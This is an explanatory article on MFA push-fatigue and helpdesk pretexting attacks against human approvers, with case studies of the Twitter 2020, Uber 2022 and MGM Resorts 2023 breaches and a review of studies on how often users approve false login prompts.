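# Push-notification fatigue and helpdesk pretexting as attacks on human approvers

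## What an approval is and how attackers obtain one

Many computer security controls rely on an approver, a person who must agree before an action can go ahead. For example, an employee taps a button on a phone to confirm a login, a helpdesk agent gives a locked-out colleague a new password, or a manager countersigns a payment.

An attacker who cannot break the software around such a control may still be able to get a person to approve the request. Public incident reports describe two main methods. In push fatigue, the attacker repeatedly sends login prompts to an employee's phone until the employee approves one. In pretexting, the attacker gets help or information by playing a false role, such as an IT agent or an employee who has lost a phone. Intruders used one or both methods against Twitter in 2020, Uber in 2022 and the casino operator MGM Resorts in 2023. The criminal group Scattered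 Spider also uses both, according to *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in Canada, Australia and Britain. The agencies updated the advisory in July 2025.

### Three ordinary approvals

Take an invented haulage firm. Nadia works in accounts, Owen answers the IT helpdesk, and Ruth, the finance manager, countersigns large payments.

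Nadia types her username and password into her firm's login page. The firm uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a phone or a hardware key. The identity platform, the service that checks logins for all the firm's applications, therefore sends her phone a push prompt, which is a notification with buttons to approve or deny the login. Nadia taps "approve", and the platform opens a session in her browser, which lets her read mail and use the accounts system without logging in again. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes the same flow, in which the prompt goes out only after someone has entered the right password.

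On Wednesday Nadia drops her phone under a forklift and can no longer receive prompts, so she rings Owen. He asks for her staff number and date of birth, finds that both match the personnel record, takes the broken phone off her account and registers a new one. The call lasts six minutes. This is account recovery, the process that restores access when someone has lost a password or second factor. It is awkward because Nadia has lost the thing that would normally prove her identity. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recognises four general classes of recovery: a code saved in advance, a code sent to an address on record, a trusted contact who receives a code, and a repeat of the identity checks made when the account began. An organisation may also add a conversation with an agent like Owen, provided it analyses the risk and documents the method. NIST expects recovery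 to be rare and sometimes slow, whereas a call as quick as Owen's is convenient for impostors as well as staff.

On Friday Nadia enters a payment of £84,000 to a tyre supplier. Releasing it is a privileged action, meaning one that can do unusual harm. Other examples are granting administrator rights and exporting the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system. The firm therefore applies a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to agree before the action can happen. The money leaves only after Ruth has opened the payment record, compared the payee and amount with the invoice, and approved the payment. NIST's glossary definition of *dual authorization* requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so a second signature from someone who could not recognise a bad payment does not meet it.

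### Identity, binding and content

For an approval to be sound, the requester must be who they claim to be (identity), the approval must apply only to that request (binding), and the action must be warranted and be what it appears to be (content).

Binding is probably the least familiar of these, and Monday's login shows why it matters. Nadia taps on her phone, but the session opens in whichever browser sent the password. Suppose someone in another city enters Nadia's password just as she is logging in. Two prompts arrive. If they show only the two buttons, she can't tell which prompt belongs to the screen in front of her.

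The remedy in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* is a secret that the user transfers between the login screen and the phone, which ties the approval to that login. The secret works only once and expires within ten minutes. A bare "approve" button has no such secret. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Alex Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, used the term "simple approvals" for those that users can give without any context of the session, and he included prompts that require a PIN. A PIN is evidence that the right person is holding the phone, but it doesn't show whose login that person is approving.

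The approvers at the haulage firm have very different views of the three facts.

| Approver | Identity | Binding | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, with a plain push prompt | Knows whether she is logging in at that moment | Cannot tell which login screen the prompt belongs to | Sees at most the application and a rough location, and nothing of what the session is for |
| Owen, at the helpdesk | Hears a voice and compares answers with a record | Sees which account he is changing, but not who holds the new phone | Has only the caller's word that the old phone is broken |
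| Ruth, countersigning | Sees that the request came from Nadia's account, but not who is using it | Depends on whether the system ties her yes to that exact payment record | Sees the payee, the amount and the invoice |

Nadia is an unusual approver because, at login, she is also supposed to be the requester. She knows better than anyone whether she has just typed her password, so if a prompt arrives while she is eating lunch, she has all the information she needs to refuse it. The plain prompt leaves her exposed mainly when she is busy, when she is logging in to something else, or when somebody has given her a reason to expect it.

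Ruth sees the content of a request best, but she relies on the other two for the requester's identity. If Owen has handed Nadia's account to a stranger, the stranger's payment reaches Ruth under Nadia's name. The FBI and CISA report a similar tactic by Scattered Spider, which, once inside, contacts employees over the victim's own internal communication tools to gain higher privileges. NIST's text for the two-person rule, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, presents the rule as a way to reduce insider threats and suggests rotating the duty so that the two approvers do not collude. Rotation does little to stop an outsider who tells two honest approvers the same false story.

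### Push fatigue

Push fatigue usually begins with a password that the attacker already has. According to CISA, the password often comes from a list leaked from another website or from password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Scattered Spider also buys employees' credentials on illicit marketplaces. Attackers seem to have little trouble getting credentials. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, excluding those that began with an error or an insider's misuse. Brokers who sell access to company networks typically asked about $700 for an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's.

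The attacker enters Nadia's password on the login page, which sends a prompt to her phone. She denies it, and the attacker enters the password again. CISA describes users receiving hundreds of prompts in a short period and eventually approving one for any of several reasons. Nadia may hit the wrong button, approve out of annoyance to make the phone stop, or mistake one of the prompts for a login of her own. If she approves out of annoyance, she knows that the requests are not hers. If she is confused, she thinks she is approving her own login, and a plain prompt has no binding to a specific login that would let her notice the mistake.

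Other names for the attack include MFA fatigue, push bombing and prompt bombing. Attackers use text messages and phone calls as well as apps, according to *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques. Prompt bombing accounts for 14% of social engineering incidents (those in which the attacker deceives people), compared with 30% for pretexting and 57% for phishing, according to the security company DomainTools' summary of Verizon's 2025 report.

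Because the password check comes before the prompt, a prompt that Nadia did not cause is evidence of compromise. According to Weinert, repeated requests mean that the attacker has the correct password, while CISA writes that a denied request could mean this. CISA's more careful wording is better because MITRE ATT&CK notes an exception. Where a company lets staff reset their own passwords online and uses push notifications to confirm the reset, an attacker without any password may be able to trigger those notifications, though an unexpected one would still mean that somebody is trying to get into Nadia's account.

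Tapping "deny" is therefore not enough, because it stops one login but leaves the password in the attacker's hands. CISA wants users to report denied prompts to their security team, and the team to find out what caused them. Weinert advises having the user change the password, which also stops the prompts.

### Pretexting in two directions

Verizon uses "phishing" for asynchronous attacks, in which the attacker sends a message and waits for somebody to act on it. In pretexting, a live person converses with the target by phone, text or email and can answer doubts as they come up. Verizon therefore counts vishing, or phishing by voice call, as pretexting despite its name. The distinction matters for defense because an employee can learn to check an email for an odd sender, but a helpdesk agent needs rules for handling a plausible caller, and those rules conflict with a job that consists of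 being helpful.

Attackers got in through pretexting in 6% of the breaches Verizon counted and through phishing in 16%. The pretexting share was unchanged from the year before, within statistical error. Verizon began to track pretexting as a separate entry method because a significant number of high-profile ransomware breaches had started with it.

A caller can pose as IT staff when calling an employee, or as an employee when calling IT. The two approaches pressure different approvers and give the attacker different things.

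When the caller poses as IT, the target is Nadia. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider's callers have tried to get people in her position to reveal passwords and the one-time codes that some firms use as a second factor, and to install software that lets an outsider control the computer. Nadia cannot see who is calling, and real IT departments do sometimes call. Verizon often found that attackers first create a fake IT emergency for the user, which gives them a reason to request access. The Twitter intruders posed as IT in 2020, as did the Uber attacker in 2022, who also used push fatigue. The two tactics work well together because a message from "IT" can explain away prompts that would otherwise look alarming.

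When the caller poses as an employee, the target is Owen. HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, warned hospitals and other health organisations about such calls in its alert *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024). According to the passage quoted in Industrial Cyber's *HHS warns of social engineering attacks targeting IT help desks*, the caller claimed to have a broken phone and so to be unable to log in or receive MFA codes. The caller passed the identity check by giving the last four digits of the employee's social security number, the corporate ID number and other personal details, which HC3 thought had probably come from professional networking sites and earlier data breaches. The helpdesk then enrolled a new device. An agent in that position may have followed the procedure exactly. The procedure tested whether the caller knew certain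 facts about the employee that strangers could also know.

According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider often spreads its approach over several calls. It first calls to learn what a helpdesk requires for a password reset, then calls employees and helpdesks to collect those details for a chosen person, and finally calls to request the reset. An agent who takes one of the early calls may hear nothing that sounds like an attack. The approver may also work for a company other than the victim. The group targets contracted helpdesks that serve large companies, and it has persuaded mobile carriers to move an employee's phone number to a SIM card the group controls, so that it can receive that employee's MFA prompts.

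Deceiving Owen gains the attacker more than deceiving Nadia does. A tap from Nadia opens one session, but a reset by Owen can give the attacker a new password and a registered phone. From then on, the attacker receives and approves the prompts, so Nadia has no chance to refuse them. She may not notice anything wrong until her own login stops working, unless the firm follows NIST, which requires a notice to the account holder after every recovery, with instructions for anyone who did not request it.

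### The defences by name

Most defences in use try to supply a fact that the approver cannot see. At the login prompt, number matching makes the user enter or choose a number shown on the login screen, which partly ties the approval to that login. A cap on the number of prompts the platform sends limits the annoyance instead. Phishing-resistant authentication replaces the tap with a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site, so Nadia has nothing to pass on to a caller. At the helpdesk, call-back verification requires Owen to end the incoming call and ring Nadia on a number already on record before he acts. For privileged actions, the defences are the two-person rule and a technical link that makes Ruth's approval valid for one specific payment, so a changed amount or payee needs a new approval.

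## How Uber, Twitter and MGM were breached

The evidence on these three breaches is uneven. After the Twitter hack, a regulator with the power to demand documents questioned witnesses and published its findings. Uber gave an account four days after it first acknowledged an incident. The attacker, meanwhile, was telling a fuller story that Uber did not confirm. MGM Resorts disclosed what its breach had cost but not how the intruders got in, so explanations of that breach rely on a warning from Okta, which sells login systems, about attacks on unnamed customers.

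### Twitter, July 2020

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises several of the cryptocurrency companies whose Twitter accounts the hackers took over. Its October 2020 report on the Twitter breach drew on subpoenas, witness interviews and documents (CNN, 2020). The report is the strongest single piece of evidence on how any of the three intrusions began.

According to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*, the hackers appear to have researched employees' job titles and functions so that they could pass for Twitter's IT department. They don't seem to have started with a stolen password. Twitter had moved to remote working in March 2020, and its employees now reached internal systems through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. The VPN often had problems, so a call from IT would probably have seemed normal.

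The calls began on the afternoon of 14 July. One or more hackers phoned several Twitter employees, claimed to be from the IT helpdesk, and offered to fix a VPN problem that the employee had supposedly reported. They then tried to steer the employee to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a similar address. The hackers typed each password into the real site while the employee was entering it on the fake one, according to the DFS passages quoted in TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure*. The real site then sent the employee an MFA request, which some employees completed. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to a former federal prosecutor's summary of the findings, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* (Cooley, 2020).

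The web address was almost the only thing that could have made the employee suspicious. The login page looked right, the caller knew personal details, and the MFA request was genuine, since it came from Twitter's own system. The request also arrived just after the employee had typed a password, when they would expect a prompt. The employee couldn't see that the request was for the hackers' login instead of their own, which is a failure of binding. The hackers didn't need to send repeated prompts, so the Twitter breach involved pretexting but not push fatigue.

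Some employees reported the calls to Twitter's internal fraud monitoring team, but at least one believed the caller. TechTarget noted that DFS did not specify what the team did with the reports. The missing detail matters to anyone who relies on staff to raise the alarm, because several employees' refusals did not protect Twitter from those who complied.

Florida prosecutors gave a slightly different account. According to a criminal affidavit reported in TechCentral's *Twitter ‘hack’ accused got system access by asking IT* (2020), the main suspect convinced an IT employee that he was a colleague who needed login credentials for the customer support platform. In the DFS account, he impersonated IT instead. The two accounts could describe different calls, since the hackers approached employees in more than one round. Where they conflict, the DFS account deserves more weight because it came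 out more than two months later, after interviews and subpoenas, while the affidavit dates from the first weeks of the case.

#### From a VPN login to celebrity accounts

The first employee account the hackers entered had no access to Twitter's account management tools, but they used it to read intranet pages that explained how to reach other internal applications. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), this knowledge helped them choose further employees to target who did have access to the tools. An approval that seemed to expose little thus helped the hackers obtain a more valuable one.

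Many people could have given them that second approval. Menn, Paul and Satter (2020), in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*, quoted two former employees who said that more than a thousand staff and contractors had access to tools that could change account settings and hand control to someone else. James Comer (2020), the senior Republican on the House Oversight Committee, cited an estimate of nearly 1,500, equal to roughly 40% of the company's workforce, in a letter to Twitter's chief executive. Twitter said that it strictly limited access and granted it only for valid business reasons. Even if everyone with access had a valid reason for it, a caller who failed with one person could try hundreds of others.

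With the tools, the hackers could reset a Twitter account's password, log in as its owner, and replace the email address on file. Twitter did not describe any requirement for a second employee to approve such changes, even for an account with millions of followers.

The hackers first used this power to sell accounts with short usernames, which are status symbols among some collectors. The teenager at the centre of the scheme offered them through middlemen and told at least one contact that he worked for Twitter. The hackers then used famous accounts, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk, to post promises to double any bitcoin that followers sent. The operation took about 24 hours, from the phone calls to the bitcoin scam.

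#### What the hackers took

By Twitter's final count, the hackers targeted 130 accounts. They tweeted from 45 of them, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. The 36 inboxes included that of an elected official in the Netherlands.

DFS put the stolen bitcoin at more than $118,000. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Montgomery, 2021), an FBI agent's sworn statement, the main address received 415 payments totalling about 12.86 bitcoin, worth $117,457.58 at the rate on 16 July. Two other addresses that appeared in some of the tweets received about $6,700. The scam might have earned more if several cryptocurrency companies had not quickly blocked attempted payments to the hackers' addresses. Selling accounts brought in about $40,000 more, but the only source for that figure is the teenager, who gave it to investigators after his arrest.

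For several hours the hackers could post from the accounts of a presidential candidate and some of the world's largest companies. They used this access for a crude scam, so the money they took is a poor measure of how serious the breach was. DFS was more worried about what somebody could have done with the same access close to an election.

Later court cases established who was responsible but added little about the calls. Graham Ivan Clark, who was 17 at the time of the hack, pleaded guilty in Florida and received three years in a juvenile facility, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter hacker pleads guilty, sentenced to 3 years*. Joseph O'Connor, a British man, received five years in 2023 for many crimes, including stalking and a separate cryptocurrency theft. In the Twitter hack he was mainly a customer, who agreed to pay $10,000 for access to one account, according to the US Department of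 Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*.

In November 2025 the High Court in London approved an order to recover cryptocurrency that O'Connor controlled, by then worth about £4.1 million. The judge recorded in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors* (Hill, 2025) that police had not traced the money to its first source. Much of the trail they did find went back to February and March 2020, months before anyone phoned Twitter's staff, so the sum should not be read as the proceeds of the Twitter hack.

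#### What Twitter changed

Twitter immediately cut back access to its internal tools and accepted that it would answer support requests more slowly. According to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*, DFS found that the company had no chief information security officer for the seven months before the hack and had added no significant controls to offset the risks of remote working.

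In a later post, Twitter said it had imposed stricter checks on employees with access to the tools, required them to give a specific reason for opening customer data, and widened its monitoring for suspicious logins. It also introduced two mandatory training sessions for people with access to non-public information and sped up its move to phishing-resistant security keys. The training was meant to make callers less likely to succeed, but the limits on access were probably just as important because they reduce what a successful caller gains.

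### Uber, September 2022

The Uber attacker started with a working password. In its *Security update* (2022), published while it was still investigating, Uber traced the breach to an outside contractor's account. The company thought it likely that malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed the password and that the attacker had then bought it on the dark web.

The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. The contractor did not approve the early requests, which kept the attacker out, but eventually accepted one. Uber did not say why the contractor accepted it, how many requests there were, or over what period they were sent. According to KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022), the attacker sent many push prompts within a single hour.

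Uber's account looks like plain push fatigue, but according to Gizmodo's *Uber Says It Was Hacked by Teenage Hacker Gang LAPSUS$*, the hacker claimed to have used social engineering to convince the contractor to authenticate. KPMG and Dark Reading both report as fact that the attacker wrote to the contractor on WhatsApp, posed as Uber's technical support, and told the contractor to accept the prompt. In KPMG's version, the attacker sent the message during the barrage of prompts and explained that accepting one would make them stop, while in Dark Reading's version the message came after the contractor had already refused. Uber's statement doesn't mention such a message, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the attacker's claim.

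#### Is "fatigue" the right word?

If the claim is true, fatigue only partly explains the approval. A contractor who has just heard from "IT" may believe that the prompts are a technical fault, and approve one to follow the official instructions for fixing it rather than because they have given up.

Each unwanted prompt would also have made the Uber attacker's story more believable. A caller who invents a problem has to persuade the target that it exists. The Twitter hackers did this by choosing a fault that staff already knew about, while the Uber attacker could make the problem appear on the contractor's phone. A contractor who had refused several prompts would also have been more inclined to welcome help.

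The difference affects how an organisation should defend itself. If repeated prompts wore the contractor down, a cap on their number might have prevented the breach. If a false IT worker talked the contractor into accepting, a single prompt could have been enough, and a way to check who was writing would have mattered more. Uber's statement that the contractor "eventually" accepted a request is consistent with either explanation, and with an accidental tap.

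The criminal case supports the identification of the attacker but doesn't establish what he wrote to the contractor. In August 2023 a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, then 18 and a member of the hacking group Lapsus$, had carried out the Uber hack and attacks on the payments company Revolut and the video game developer Rockstar Games. He had been on police bail for earlier offences at the time of the hacks. Psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, so jurors decided only whether he had committed the hacks, not whether he was guilty of a crime, according to The Record's *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay*.

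#### From one contractor to the company's tools

According to Uber, the attacker used the contractor's account to reach several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated permissions on a number of tools, including the company's Google workspace and Slack. The attack apparently did not depend on the contractor's account having broad access itself.

According to KPMG, the attacker browsed the internal network and found a script, a small program for automating routine tasks, containing an administrator's username and password. Those credentials opened the system where Uber stored its most sensitive passwords. From there he could most likely extract passwords for Uber's cloud hosting, email and documents, network administration, and two of the services that handled logins. Uber confirmed the broad outcome but did not describe this route, so the script and the password store are less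 certain than the elevated permissions.

Companies buy a password store to keep powerful credentials in one well-protected place. If KPMG is right, the credentials for opening this one were in a file that an ordinary user of the network could read. After reading it, the attacker needed nobody's approval. Access to the login services is especially serious because whoever administers them can influence who receives a prompt and whether one is required.

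The contractor could not have seen any of this. The request on the phone concerned only a contractor's login, and nothing about it would have suggested that approving it could give an attacker access to the company's cloud systems in a few steps. It would therefore be unfair to treat the approval as the sole cause of the breach, although it was the last point at which a person could have refused.

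#### The damage and the response

The attacker announced himself in a message to a company-wide Slack channel and changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image to employees. He also appears to have downloaded some Slack messages and information from a tool the finance team used for invoices.

Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the public-facing systems that run its apps, user accounts, or the databases that store card numbers and trip histories. It also found no changes to its code. He did get into the company's dashboard at HackerOne, where outside researchers report security flaws. Those reports could have shown him weaknesses to exploit, but Uber said it had already fixed every flaw in the ones he was able to open. Its ride and delivery services kept running throughout.

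Prosecutors later put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million, according to Insurance Journal (2023). That is about 25 times what the Twitter hackers took in bitcoin, but the Twitter figure counts only what the public lost to the scam and excludes any harm to the company.

In response, Uber blocked the affected accounts or reset their passwords, disabled many internal tools, and replaced the digital keys to many of its internal services. It also froze changes to its code, added monitoring, and made employees log in again before they could use the tools. The only change Uber mentioned to the approval step was "further strengthening" its MFA policies, and it did not say whether it would remove the simple approve button.

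### MGM Resorts, September 2023

The MGM breach was the most expensive of the three and is the least well documented. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2023), MGM Resorts told customers that an unauthorised third party had obtained personal information on 11 September 2023, but did not explain how the intruder got in.

In the best-known account of the MGM breach, an attacker found an employee on a professional networking site, made one short call to the helpdesk posing as that employee, and gained access minutes later. The account seems to come from the attackers' side, and MGM did not confirm it in its notice. It is plausible, since the health department's alert describes similar callers deceiving helpdesks, but little else supports the details.

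#### The pattern in Okta's notice

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) provides better evidence on the method. It was first published on 1 September, ten days before the theft at MGM. In the preceding weeks, several of Okta's American customers had reported the same kind of attack, in which callers tried to persuade IT service desk staff to remove every MFA factor from the accounts of highly privileged users.

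Okta did not name MGM, and it could not have been describing the theft of 11 September, because the network addresses it listed date from 29 July to 19 August. Others have linked the attacks Okta described to MGM. For example, *Okta cross-tenant impersonation* (Matthews, 2023), a blog post from the security company Expel, states that the strategy gained worldwide attention when attackers used it to deploy ransomware against MGM. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence for that claim. The reconstruction below therefore describes the attacks Okta saw, and it applies to MGM only if Matthews is right.

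Okta concluded that before they phoned the helpdesk, the callers either already had the passwords of privileged accounts or could interfere with the company directory that checked those passwords. Only the second factor still kept them out, and the helpdesk could remove it. Even if a single call to MGM did succeed within minutes, it would have been the last step of a longer operation.

The approver was a helpdesk agent in Owen's position, and the request resembled an ordinary one after a lost phone, but the account was unusual. The callers targeted users whom Okta calls Super Administrators, who have the highest level of control over an organisation's login system.

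#### What a reset of that account opens

A Super Administrator decides how everyone else logs in. Once the attackers had such an account, they raised the privileges of other accounts and reset the authenticators of existing administrators. In some cases they changed the rules so that logins no longer required a second factor.

The attackers also abused a feature meant for company mergers. When one firm buys another, it can set its login system to trust the other firm's, so that the new colleagues can log in without new accounts. Okta calls this inbound federation. The attackers set up their own login system and made the victim's system trust it. They could then create a user in their system with the name of a real employee at the victim. The victim's system accepted that user as the employee and gave the attackers access to the employee's applications.

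At this stage the attackers no longer need to trick anyone into approving a login. The employee they impersonate receives no prompt, because the trusted outside system has already confirmed the login. One approval from a helpdesk agent has replaced all those that staff would otherwise have given or refused. That makes it far more powerful than the tap at Uber, where the attacker still had to get from a contractor's account to something valuable.

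A system could have caught signs that the agent could not. The attackers logged in to the newly reset accounts through services that hide a user's location, using devices and network addresses that the real administrators had never used. A login from an unfamiliar device after a complete reset is suspicious for any account. For accounts with that much power, Okta recommended blocking connections from services that hide the user's location.

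#### The cost to MGM

MGM Resorts estimated in an October 2023 filing that the incident had reduced its September earnings by about $100 million across its Las Vegas Strip and regional properties. The earnings measure excludes interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation, and restructuring or rent costs, so the estimate is closer to lost operating profit than to lost sales. Palmeri (2023), in *MGM Resort’s devastating computer hacking that shut down many casino and hotel*, reported that many services at the company's casino hotels were shut down. Guests had trouble booking through the website and mobile apps, and September occupancy was 88%, down from 93% a year earlier.

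MGM spent less than $10 million in one-off expenses on technology consultants, lawyers and other outside help, according to RTTNews' *MGM Resorts Estimates $100 Mln Loss From September Cyberattacks* (2023). Business interruption caused nearly all the financial harm.

The $100 million is MGM's own estimate, and its published results are not a good check on it. Its revenue on the Las Vegas Strip fell by 8% that quarter, but Hotel Management Network attributed the fall to both the attack and MGM's sale of the Mirage, a large hotel. MGM expected no material effect on its results for the year and forecast October occupancy of 93%, one point below the previous October. A loss of that size was serious, but it did not threaten the survival of a company with quarterly revenue of about $4 billion.

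The estimate also leaves out harm to customers. The intruders obtained names, contact details, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers, which could be used to impersonate the customers.

#### Okta's advice

MGM's October disclosures do not describe any changes at its helpdesk. Okta's recommendations are the nearest substitute. On 9 September, two days before the theft at MGM, Okta added a suggestion that customers restrict their helpdesk roles to exclude highly privileged administrators. An agent deceived by a caller then cannot reset those administrators' accounts, which makes the measure more reliable than asking agents to judge callers better.

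Okta also advised helpdesks to add visual verification to their identity checks, and companies to use phishing-resistant methods for account recovery as well as ordinary logins. It recommended alerting the security team whenever somebody resets all of a user's authentication factors. It also recommended giving administrators only the permissions their daily work requires, and granting further permissions for a limited time after two people had authorised them.

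In March 2024 Okta updated the notice to include features it had built since. One requires administrators to authenticate again before each sensitive action, so a stolen session alone is no longer enough. Another ties an administrator's session to the network it started from.

### Which facts the approvers lacked

The attacks differed in which of identity, binding and content failed. Binding mattered most in the Twitter case, where employees approved a login they thought was their own. In the attacks that Okta described, binding in the narrow sense held, because the agent agreed to reset one account and the system reset that account. A tighter technical link between the approval and the request would not have stopped these attacks, because the request itself was false.

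The Uber breach is harder to classify. The contractor was not logging in, so they already knew enough to refuse the login requests, and they refused several times. Whether binding played any part depends on why they finally accepted one.

| Breach | Identity | Binding | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Failed. Employees took the callers for Twitter's IT helpdesk | Failed. The MFA request belonged to the hackers' login, which employees mistook for their own | Failed. A supposed VPN repair gave outsiders a way into internal systems | DFS investigation and Twitter's statement; a Florida affidavit differs on the caller's role |
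| Uber, 2022 | Failed. The person logging in was not the contractor; a false IT worker may also have vouched for the prompt | Unclear. It failed if the contractor mistook the prompt for a login of their own | Failed. Nothing in a contractor's login request pointed to the tools within reach | Uber's statement; the WhatsApp message is the attacker's claim |
| MGM, 2023, if it followed the pattern Okta described | Failed. The agent took the caller for a privileged employee | Held. The agent reset the account that the caller had named | Failed. An apparently routine recovery handed over control of the login system | Okta's notice, which does not name MGM; the short phone call is unconfirmed |

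## How often people approve a false request

The contractor at Uber refused several prompts before accepting one, and some of the Twitter employees who took a call from "IT" reported it while others complied. Cases like these don't establish an approval rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed at other companies. Published rates from researchers and security companies range from about 1% to 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what users were doing when the prompt arrived, so a rate means little without that information.

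### Microsoft's 1%

In a September 2022 blog post, Weinert wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Weinert attributed the figure to Microsoft's own studies but didn't describe their method, so outsiders can't tell how many users the company studied, what the prompts looked like, or whether the requests came from attackers or from a test. The figure also seems to include approvals by phone call and text message, which people may treat differently from app notifications.

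The figure of about 1% is still useful as an order-of-magnitude estimate. If an attacker had working passwords for 300 of a firm's employees and sent each one prompt, about three would approve. The figure is of limited use for studying push fatigue, though, because it covers only the first prompt.

### When the prompt follows a real login

*Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) tested a situation much less favourable to the user, in which an attacker has the password, knows roughly when the user logs in, and starts a second login moments later. The phone then shows the attacker's prompts and the user's own at the same time, with the attacker's on top.

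Twenty people each logged in 32 times to a test service, using a computer and phone that the researchers supplied. The phone showed one genuine prompt in half of the sessions, and one genuine prompt plus two from a simulated attacker in the other half. Beforehand, the researchers explained what the prompts were for, advised participants to check the login details on them, and said that they could deny or ignore anything that looked wrong. They did not say that the study was about attacks.

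Participants approved at least one of the attacker's prompts in 68.2% of sessions when the prompts showed a different location and network address from the user's. When the details matched, they did so in 98.7% of sessions, about as often as they approved genuine logins. The overall figure of 82.7% combines the two conditions, which the researchers ran equally often, so it isn't the approval rate for either type of attack.

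Timing matters so much because a prompt sent during a login removes the user's best reason to refuse, which is knowing that they aren't logging in. Just after Nadia has typed her password, she expects a prompt and has to approve one to get on with her work. If she approves the attacker's prompt first, her own login still hasn't gone through, so she approves the next one too and blames the delay on a glitch. Nineteen of the 20 participants noticed several prompts for one login. Of those 19, only four suspected an attack, seven thought the login system had generated the extra prompts, and eight had no idea where they came from.

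Users can quite reasonably blame the system for an extra prompt. In *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of the Duo login service, timed-out push prompts were the largest category of Duo-related login failures, and users commonly complained about repeated daily prompts. People who often have to retry a login have learned that an extra prompt is usually harmless.

A second small experiment supports this. In *Exploring Phone-Based Authentication Vulnerabilities in Single Sign-On Systems*, Tolbert, Hess and colleagues studied attacks that exploit a login the user has already begun, including one that delays the user's login so that the attacker's prompt arrives when the user expects one. None of the 12 participants who reached the authenticator test noticed the attack.

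These experiments show that well-timed prompts can fool most people, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Jubur and colleagues tested mostly young graduates, on accounts that held nothing of value to them, and attacked half of the logins. Participants may have been more alert than usual because attacks were so frequent, or less alert because they logged in many times in quick succession. The researchers did not test prompts sent at random times, which they expected users would mostly reject or ignore.

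The laboratory result and Microsoft's 1% can be reconciled if few false prompts arrive just after a real login. For illustration, if one false prompt in a hundred arrived then, and users approved 68% of those and refused all the others, the overall approval rate would be about 0.7%. An attacker who can arrange the timing, as the callers did at Twitter by talking employees through a login, can expect an approval rate closer to the laboratory's.

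### Why push looked no worse than typed codes

In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt, Weinert and colleagues, all of whom worked at Microsoft, examined real attacks on business accounts. They started with 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked between April and September 2022, and looked back over the 30 days before each leak was discovered. Through manual review, they found 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had definitely tried to use the password.

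MFA failed to keep the attackers out of 1.44% of those accounts. The failure rate was 0.97% for notifications from Microsoft's Authenticator app, 0.99% for one-time codes that users read off the app and typed in, and 1.66% for text messages. (The paper's headline figure, that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, is less relevant here because it includes accounts that nobody attacked.)

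The similar rates for notifications and typed codes are surprising, because a person can approve an unrequested notification with one careless tap but has to pass a code on to the attacker. Perhaps few of the attackers tried very hard. Meyer and colleagues counted compromised accounts, so an account whose owner received one prompt counts the same as one whose owner received fifty, and they did not report how many prompts anyone received. If most attackers were working through long lists of leaked passwords and gave up when the site asked for a second factor, every method would appear effective.

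Typed codes also have their own weakness, since a user can type one into a fake login page or read it out to a caller. Some of the notifications may have used number matching, which almost 10,000 organisations were using every day by September 2022, according to Weinert. The paper does not separate those organisations' prompts from prompts with only an "approve" button.

The near-tie is also based on very few cases. The paper doesn't give the number of accounts using each method, but an overall rate of 1.44% is possible only if about two-thirds of them relied on text messages. That leaves roughly 2,500 accounts using the two app methods, with about 25 break-ins in total. With so few break-ins, the two methods could show similar rates even if one were twice as risky as the other.

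Microsoft's 1% is the share of users who accept a first request. The later figure, 0.97%, is the share of accounts lost in a month to whatever methods the attackers chose, so it does not confirm Microsoft's.

### Field data from 2023 and 2024

The figures so far all date from 2021 and 2022, but Duo's owner, Cisco, has published more recent ones. *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*, from its threat research group, Cisco Talos, covers 15,000 push attacks on businesses between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. Most who accepted had received between one and five requests, and a very small number had received 20 to 50.

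American users received the most false prompts between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people log in for the day. Most failed attempts ended in "no response", meaning the user let the prompt expire after 60 seconds. Cisco Talos concluded that attackers tend to send a user a few prompts and then move on to someone else. If attackers behaved the same way in 2022, that would help explain why notifications did so well in Microsoft's data.

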